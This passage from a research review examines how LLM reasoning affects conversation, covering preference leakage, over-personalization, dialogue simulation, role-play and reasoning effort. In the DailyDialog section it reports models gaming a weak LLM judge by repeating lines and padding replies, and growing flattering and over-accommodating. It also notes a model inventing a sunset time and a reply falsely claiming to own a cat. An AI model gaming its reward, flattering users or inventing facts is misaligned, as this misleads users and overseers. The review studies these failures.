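The posterior is each product divided by their total, 0.198. The prior is highest for the user's usual taste, but someone who wanted their own favourite would have had less reason to mention a guest, so the likelihood for that row is low. The two vegetarian rows add up to a 91% chance that the vegetarian preference applies, and the two Sichuan rows add up to a 31% chance that the Sichuan preference does. The assistant should therefore offer a vegetarian recipe and leave Sichuan out. If the user had asked only for a dinner recipe, the first two likelihoods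 might be swapped, and the vegetarian Sichuan dish would be the most probable, at 83%.

A language model can't reliably supply such probabilities, so RP-Reasoner uses ranks. For each intent, the model generates the request the user would have written and estimates how close it is to the real one. RP-Reasoner ranks the intents by closeness (the likelihood rank) and by plausibility (the prior rank), then picks the intent with the lowest sum. In the example, the four rows have likelihood ranks of 3, 1, 2 and 3 and prior ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sums are 4, 3, 5 and 7, so the second row is chosen again.

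Ranks discard the size of the differences, which can change the answer. If the priors were 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, Bayes' rule would give the vegetarian Sichuan dish a probability of 86%, but the ranks would be unchanged and would still favor the second row.

### Free reasoning and prescribed steps

Feng, Gan and colleagues compared RP-Reasoner with simpler prompts, both on RPEval and on real failures from a commercial assistant. The table shows how often the model handled a single preference correctly and how often it got every preference in a request right:

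| Prompt | RPEval, single | RPEval, all | Commercial, single | Commercial, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.0% | 1.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| Reminder to judge relevance | 39.5% | 1.3% | 24.1% | 12.6% |
| Free step-by-step reasoning | 39.5% | 6.7% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| RP-Reasoner | 52.2% | 24.0% | 83.4% | 73.4% |

Free reasoning did slightly better than the plain prompt on RPEval but worse on the commercial cases. RP-Reasoner did best throughout. The commercial cases were all ones an assistant had already got wrong, so they can't show whether RP-Reasoner would make good replies worse.

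The reminder did badly here, although a similar instruction worked well in BenchPreS. This may be because formal letters have well-known norms, so a model told to respect them can identify what to leave out. Requests for music or a gift have no such norms, so the model has to work out the user's intent.

Jang and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, telling Gemma to label every preference during its reasoning and then write the reply. Leakage fell from 9.57 to 5.08 on BenchPreS, from 8.31 to 5.07 on RPEval's stated preferences and from 7.07 to 6.54 on its implied ones. With reasoning off and the labels written in the answer, leakage was lower still, at 1.83, 4.89 and 5.47. Having to commit to labels seems to matter more than being able to reason privately. With the visible labels, however, Gemma wrongly suppressed 36% of the suitable preferences on BenchPreS.

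The most promising version uses two calls. In the first, the model labels the preferences without knowing that it will have to write a reply. In the second, it receives those labels in the prompt. On BenchPreS, this cut Gemma's leakage to 1.06, and its replies reflected suitable preferences as well as when it replied without labeling first. Across the four models, two calls produced less leakage than a single call in nine of 12 cases. All three exceptions were on RPEval, where the models' labels were less accurate.

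Explicit reasoning therefore helps a model choose relevant preferences when it decides whether each one applies before it starts planning the reply. Free reasoning doesn't work as well, probably because the model can work out how to fit a preference in without considering whether it is relevant.

### Preferences that models know and do not use

Models also make the opposite mistake. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user whose peanut allergy comes up in an email that the assistant polishes. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts.

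They gave 16 memory systems two tests on each of 1,000 preferences. The "Know" test asks about the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test presents a situation in which the preference should matter but doesn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic. The utilization rate is the share of remembered preferences that the system also used:

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{known and used}}}{N_{\text{known}}}$$

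GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences that users had stated openly, but used only 37.9% of those it recalled. Even the best systems used, on average, no more than about two thirds of what they recalled. Usage rates were lowest for preferences about health and therapy, where a mistake can do the most harm.

The researchers then examined 722 failures by Mem0, which stores short facts taken from conversations. When they gave the model the original conversation, 30.7% of the failures disappeared. Another 53.0% disappeared only when they stated the preference outright, and the remaining 16.2% persisted even then. Reasoning might help with the second group, since the model has to extract a preference from a conversation, but the researchers did not compare reasoning modes.

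A model that applied everything it knew about a user would do well on the Act test, where every situation calls for the preference, but would fail BenchPreS. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this trade-off the "over-personalization tax", meaning that models that get better at using what they know about a user may also use it too often. In their tests, adding a memory module increased over-personalization in some models and reduced it in others.

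An assistant can partly manage the trade-off by considering what each mistake would cost. If $p$ is the probability that a preference applies, the assistant should use it when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{extra}}$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of wrongly leaving it out and $C_{\text{extra}}$ the cost of wrongly including it. If missing an allergy is 50 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should take it into account whenever the chance that it matters is above about 2%. For a liking for Sichuan food, the two costs are probably similar, and the threshold is about 50%.

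Users may want less personalization than the tests reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people judged answers to their own questions, based on their own memories. They did not consistently prefer answers that used those memories, and they judged more aggressive personalization less favourably. Automatic evaluators favoured the personalized answers more often than the users did, so a developer who relies on these evaluators could easily reward over-personalization.

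### Asking which preferences matter

If an assistant doesn't know a user's preferences, it can ask, but it first has to decide which ones are worth asking about. PrefDisco tests this with 100 fictional people and problems from ten existing benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to social situations. Each of 21 models answered in three ways: without any information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full list of relevant preferences. Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions had achieved:

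$$100\times\frac{\text{after asking}-\text{generic}}{\text{preferences given}-\text{generic}}$$

A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as having the list, and a negative score means that the generic reply suited the user better. Scores were negative for 61 (29.0%) of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to suit the user better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more improved the fit on social problems and worsened it on mathematics and science.

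Reasoning models had no consistent advantage, though the comparison is again between different models. OpenAI's o4-mini improved on its generic replies in all ten benchmarks, o3-mini in only one, and GPT-4o, which does not reason, in nine.

Personalising the answers also made them less accurate. The models got 65.2% of problems right with generic replies, 61.8% when they had the list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Most of the drop occurred without any questions, so the extra conversation can't be the main cause.

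PrefDisco's choice of which attributes matter is open to doubt. A language model chose the relevant attributes for each task, and when three people checked a sample, the choices matched their majority view only 61.5% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The three people agreed with one another only moderately, so a real user may have been glad to answer some of the questions that PrefDisco counts as irrelevant.

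## Whether the harm comes from reasoning or from training

Turning off a model's reasoning doesn't undo the training that taught it to reason. If that training made the model stiff, it may sound stiff in both modes, and comparing the two modes will show no harm from reasoning. To separate the effects of reasoning and training, researchers have to change what they reward a model for, both with and without reasoning.

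### Two rewards, with and without reasoning

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3B Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday conversations. They trained the model with and without reasoning under each of two rewards.

For one reward, an LLM judge compared the model's reply with what the person had actually said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for including the same information. The other reward was the probability the model assigned to the person's words. Without reasoning, training on this second reward amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on human replies.

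| Training | Reasoning | Judge's reward (out of 2) | Log probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| LLM judge | Off | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| LLM judge | On | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Human replies | Off | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Human replies | On | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log probability closer to zero means the model better predicted what people said. These figures are probably averages per token. If so, the best version typically gave each token of a human reply a probability of about 29%, while the version that reasoned and learned from the judge gave it about 0.004%. For the win rates, two annotators compared each model's replies with the human replies in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply.

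When the model was trained with the judge's scores as the reward, reasoning raised those scores but made the model much worse at predicting people. Its replies became long and over-accommodating, with repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Reasoning improved the model's predictions when the training target was human replies instead. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever a model is trained to do.

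The choice of reward clearly mattered, but the benefit of reasoning is less certain. The two versions trained on human replies differed by only 2.5 percentage points in win rate, or five of the annotators' 200 judgements. The main evidence that reasoning helped is therefore the log probabilities.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Without reasoning, a model's probability for a human reply is easy to calculate. With reasoning, it depends on what the model happens to write first. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the person's reply and $z$ one piece of reasoning the model might write. The overall probability of the reply is an average over all possible reasoning:

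$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is how likely the model is to write that reasoning, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is how likely the human reply is after it. There are far too many possible values of $z$ to add up, so Gandhi and colleagues sample some and maximise the average log probability instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,z)\bigr]\;\le\;\log p(y\mid x)$$

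The inequality holds because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average (Jensen's inequality). $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore a lower bound on the quantity the researchers care about.

For example, suppose someone says that their cat ran away and that they still hope she will return. The model is equally likely to reason that the speaker needs sympathy or that it should ask for details. With invented numbers, the person's actual reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first thought and 0.1 after the second. Its overall probability is 0.25, with a log of −1.39. The separate logs are −0.92 and −2.30, and their average is −1.61, slightly below the true value. The gap is

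$$\log p(y\mid x)-\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y)\bigr)$$

which measures how much the human reply, once known, would change our estimate of what the model had been thinking. If every thought made the reply equally likely, the gap would be zero. The bound is lower for a model whose reasoning is hit and miss.

To raise the bound, training follows its gradient, which has two parts:

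$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log p(y\mid x,z)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\log p(y\mid x,z)-b)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\bigr]$$

The first part makes the human reply more likely after the reasoning, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The second part changes the reasoning. As in GRPO, the baseline $b$ is a group average, here over 16 samples for the same conversation. If the example's two thoughts formed a group, $b$ would be −1.61. The sympathetic thought would score +0.69 and the other −0.69, so the model would learn to think of sympathy first.

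RLMT has a similar form, with a reward model's score in place of the log probability. But the reward model scores replies written by the model being trained, which can learn to write whatever scores well. The log probability is computed on a reply written by a person, so the model can't increase its reward by padding the reply. If people in the data answer briefly and informally, reasoning is rewarded only for making a brief, informal answer more likely.

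If the researchers measured the −10.2 in the table after sampled reasoning, as they did in training, the bound applies here too, and the figure understates the true probability of the human reply. Reasoning that settles on one reply makes every other reply very unlikely, including the human one, even when the chosen reply sounds natural. This problem doesn't affect the annotators' verdict, and the annotators never preferred the judge-trained model's replies.

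### A weak judge and a narrow task

The judge was the same small Qwen model that the researchers were training, and it was easy to fool. Some versions repeated recent lines word for word, asked needless questions or offered several possible replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the judge during training.

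The reward also left out style. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it, but even Claude Opus 4.5's style ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with human ones. The remaining criteria measured whether the reply kept the meaning and information of the human one, so extra material lowered the score only a little. This experiment shows that reasoning can make replies less natural when the reward leaves out style, but other judges may not have the same effect. Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model trained on human choices, and people in a small test tended to prefer the resulting replies.

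A judge can also assess human-likeness directly. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), the judge is given a user's past behaviour and two replies, one from the user and one from a model, and rates which is more likely to be real, partly by communication style. This should make a long, gushing reply easier to identify as the model's.

Predicting what people say is also different from being a good assistant. In the conversation about the lost cat, the best version replied, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." The researchers present this as empathetic, and it is better than the reply from the fine-tuned model without reasoning, which asked a question the speaker had already answered. But an assistant's claim to have a cat would be false, and someone who has just lost theirs might not want to hear about another.

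### Teaching a model to think in character

Feng and colleagues blamed poor role-play on reasoning that drifts away from the character and makes the reply too formal. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, tried to correct both faults by training Llama-3-8B.

In the first stage of the role-aware reasoning method, a larger reasoning model answers role-playing prompts with instructions to consider the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives. Llama then learns to produce the same reasoning and replies without those instructions.

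The second stage deals with style. The larger model reasons about scenes that need logical analysis and scenes that need vivid interaction, once in a factual style and once in a style based on knowledge of the character. This gives each scene a suitable version $y^+$ and an unsuitable one $y^-$. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\pi(y^+\mid x)-\pi(y^-\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is Llama's probability for a version and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the suitable version becomes more likely than the other.

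A judge model scored the results on CharacterBench, a role-playing benchmark:

| Version of Llama | Human-likeness | Engagement | Average of 13 qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original dialogues, no reasoning | 2.56 | 2.74 | 3.19 |
| Trained on a reasoning model's output, reasoning skipped | 2.61 | 2.83 | 3.49 |
| Same model, ordinary reasoning | 2.68 | 2.84 | 3.57 |
| Same model, prolonged reasoning | 2.14 | 2.62 | 3.05 |
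| Role-aware reasoning | 2.78 | 2.93 | 3.69 |

Most of the improvement came from training. Learning from the larger model's output raised the average by 0.30 even when Llama didn't reason. Ordinary reasoning added 0.08, and role-aware reasoning added another 0.12. But too much reasoning did harm. When the researchers replaced the model's attempts to stop reasoning with words such as "wait", its human-likeness fell well below that of the model that never reasoned.

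Removing the training stage aimed at style made little difference. Human-likeness fell from 2.78 to 2.76, and engagement rose slightly to 3.01. Without the first stage, which trains the model to keep the character in mind, the two scores fell to 2.30 and 2.22. Like much of the critics' own evidence, this suggests that losing focus is a bigger problem than sounding formal. But that version had also missed its main training in how to reason, which may explain part of the drop.

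The scores warrant some caution because a rival method called Neeko has exactly the same 13 results as the basic Llama in the first row, which looks like a copying error.

### Rewarding natural messages

Song and colleagues tested a 27B model on Chinese private messaging and found that it scored slightly lower on concision and rhythm when it reasoned. They also tried to train such faults away. They first fine-tuned models on 16,436 message decisions from simulated conversations that had passed their checks, some after repairs. They then used GRPO with rewards from the test's ten-part checklist.

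Part of the reward concentrates on weak skills. For each skill $k$, the system keeps a running estimate of the model's ability, $\theta_k$, between 0 and 1, and multiplies that skill's weight by

$$d_k=1.2-\theta_k$$

A skill at 0.5 gets a multiplier of 0.7, while one at 0.95 gets 0.25. Another factor gives more weight to skills whose score in the current conversation is close to the model's usual level, so training concentrates on what the model is ready to learn.

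The trained 27B models ran with reasoning on and the trained 9B models with it off. Scores are out of 100, and the last column gives the share of valid conversations that passed every check:

| Model | Reasoning | Naturalness | Concision | Rhythm | Whole conversation | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, untrained | Off | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 85.2 | 7.3% |
| 27B, untrained | On | 95.9 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 16.0% |
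| 27B, fine-tuned | On | 95.7 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 98.7 | 19.0% |
| 27B, fine-tuned and GRPO | On | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 39.0% |
| 9B, untrained | Off | 89.4 | 83.7 | 81.2 | 62.2 | 0% |
| 9B, fine-tuned | Off | 95.7 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 13.0% |
| 9B, fine-tuned and GRPO | Off | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 86.5 | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning alone did little to improve the 27B model's messages, but GRPO more than recovered what the model had lost by reasoning. Evidently, a model can reason and still write short, well-paced messages. But this doesn't show that training caused the original problem, because the right reward could also compensate for a problem caused by reasoning.

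The fully trained 9B model wrote slightly more natural and concise messages than the 27B one but was much worse at keeping track of the conversation, scoring 70.8 for consistency against 98.4. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether it scored lower because it was smaller or because it didn't reason. To find out, they would need to test the trained 27B model with reasoning off and a trained 9B model with it on.

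The measured gains may also overstate the real improvement, because the GRPO stage used the same characters, scenarios and judges as the test. The DailyDialog experiment also shows how far an LLM judge's scores can differ from what people prefer. Training also had at least one side effect. The share of the 27B model's conversations that passed every check for taking the initiative fell from 98% to 88%.

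### The cost of learning to reason

Other evidence suggests that training a chat model to reason can damage it in ways that turning reasoning off doesn't repair. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) compared four reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. They also forced the reasoning models to answer immediately, a method they call Zero-Thinking.

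They describe the result as a loss of helpfulness, but they measured general knowledge, language tasks and instruction following, not tone. The table shows the share of prompts passed on IFEval, a test of exact instructions, and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Each cell gives the original chat model, the reasoning model, and the reasoning model with its reasoning skipped:

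| Reasoning model | Exact instructions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 67.8% → 32.7% → 33.3% | 7.94 → 7.58 → 7.38 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 77.3% → 54.2% → 37.3% | 8.32 → 8.16 → 8.03 |
| s1.1-32B | 77.3% → 37.3% → 42.3% | 8.32 → 7.98 → 7.91 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8% → 75.6% → 63.2% | 8.11 → 8.03 → 7.33 |

If reasoning before the answer had caused the losses, skipping it should have brought the scores back up. But skipping it didn't bring any of the four models close to its earlier scores, and all four did slightly worse on MT-Bench without it. The training seems to have changed the models whether or not they reason first. Alternatively, they may have done poorly without reasoning because they had learned to answer only after it. Qwen3's developers avoided this problem by training their models to answer both with and without reasoning.

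The damage to conversation was small. Instruction-following scores fell by 14 to 40 points, but MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.4. Some of the failures on exact instructions would also matter little in chat. In one, R1-Distill-Llama-70B interpreted the request correctly and produced a suitable plan, but added an extra "the" to a closing phrase it was supposed to reproduce exactly.

On safety, however, the reasoning itself seems to have caused much of the harm in OpenThinker-32B. Skipping it raised the model's refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 46.0% to 88.5%, close to the original chat model's 95.0%. But turning reasoning on made the newer models in UniDial-EvalKit safer, so the effect of reasoning on safety probably depends on training too.

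### When conversation gets in the way of reasoning

Conversation can also make a model reason worse. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek gave eight models the same travel problems both as standalone questions and as the latest message in a conversation with a travel assistant (*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, 2026).

In one example, the user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset, which is at 19:57 according to the prompt. When asked this as a standalone question, the model works through the timetable and correctly chooses the 17:59. In the conversation, it recommends the 19:59, saying that sunset is at 21:20 and the train arrives at 21:27. The model invented that sunset time, and the train would arrive after it anyway.

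Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the standalone questions, and all of them did substantially worse in conversation. They usually wrote out their working on the standalone questions, but in conversation they tended to give an answer first and justify it afterwards, sometimes with made-up data.

Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find the cause. The number of turns mattered most. Combining the user's messages into one raised scores, and spreading a standalone question over several turns lowered them. Instructions to act as a dialogue assistant made half of the models worse, and removing the tools for searches and bookings often helped. Telling the models to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped some of them, but their answers didn't get longer.

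The models apparently gave short, direct answers because these suit conversation, and skipped the working they needed to get them right. This supports extended reasoning, because a model that reasons privately can be both brief and correct. Kartáč and colleagues call reasoning models the obvious solution but consider them impractical for this kind of dialogue, where people expect quick replies and the extra tokens cost money. Their results also show that conversational habits can conflict with careful working even in chat models without extended reasoning.

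### Training against flattery

Users who find a new reasoning assistant stiff may be reacting to something other than reasoning that changed at the same time. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that GPT-5 was colder. GPT-5 could reason, but OpenAI had also trained it to flatter users less. ChatGPT answered many messages with a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason, so reasoning can't fully explain the complaints.

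This explanation fits the same-model comparisons reasonably well. If training against flattery makes a model colder, the model should be about equally cold with reasoning on or off. Gong and colleagues found roughly this in two Gemma models. But any other change in training that made a model colder would produce the same result. Huang and colleagues used a short instruction to raise GPT-5's restraint in giving advice above GPT-4.1's, which suggests at least some of GPT-5's manner is a default that developers can change.

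Less flattery could make replies more natural. The judge-trained models in the DailyDialog experiment sounded unnatural partly because they kept affirming what the other speaker had said. But training against this habit might also remove some real warmth. Researchers could find out by training one model with and without a penalty for flattery, then testing both versions with reasoning on and off. No published study appears to have done this.

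### Reasoning only when needed

If reasoning helps with some messages and hurts with others, an assistant could reason only when it is likely to help. Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of reducing reasoning. Zero-Thinking skips it. Less-Thinking stops it at points between 10% and 90% of its original length. In Summary-Thinking, GPT-4o condenses the finished reasoning and the model answers from the summary.

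Zero-Thinking made the models safer but usually less helpful. Summary-Thinking had mixed results, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. It raised the pass rate on exact instructions from 37.3% to 54.2% for s1.1-32B and from 75.6% to 77.3% for QwQ-32B, but lowered it for the other three models. On MT-Bench, three models improved and two declined, all by less than 0.2 points.

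Less-Thinking found that full reasoning was usually not the best choice for the two models shown, and that the best stopping point varied by task. This probably exaggerates the benefit of stopping early, because Less-Thinking used the scores to pick the best of several shorter versions to compare with full reasoning. The models also tended to reason longer on answers that got worse than on answers that improved. Long reasoning may have caused the harm, or difficult prompts may have produced both long reasoning and bad answers.

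In the role-playing experiment by Tang and colleagues, the model trained on ordinary reasoning scored highest for empathetic responses when it used a short, fixed piece of reasoning (3.01). It scored 2.93 when it skipped the reasoning and lowest when it reasoned freely (2.65).

Neither Summary-Thinking nor Less-Thinking would save a user any time as tested, because the model has to finish its reasoning before anyone can summarise it or find the halfway point. A working assistant has to decide in advance. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, explains how Claude does this. Claude judges how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer, so some turns in a conversation may have reasoning and others none. Developers can influence the decision with an effort setting:

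| Effort | How often Claude reasons |
|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible; skips it for simple tasks |
| Medium | Moderately; may skip it for simple questions |
| High (the default) | Almost always |
| Extra high | Always, and at length |
| Maximum | Always, with no limit on depth |

Developers can also add a sentence such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to a single message. The guide recommends this over changing the effort level mid-conversation, because changing the level stops the system from reusing its work on earlier messages. The guide also warns that less reasoning may lower quality and tells developers to measure the effect on their own tasks.

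Complexity may be a poor test of how much reasoning a conversational message needs, though it is a sensible one for mathematics or debugging. "I'm fine, don't worry about it" is simple, but working out what the user means may take some thought. A thank-you needs no reasoning, even when it follows a long technical question that needed a lot. Claude almost always reasons at its default setting, so an assistant built on it would probably reason about small talk unless the developer lowered the effort.

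Developers can also no longer turn reasoning off in some models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, they can turn it off in Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below, but not in Claude Fable 5. They can't turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2 either, because the model always decides when and how much to reason. Researchers can still compare effort levels, or compare replies written with reasoning to replies written without it. But Claude chooses which messages to reason about, so a difference between those replies could come from the messages rather than the reasoning.
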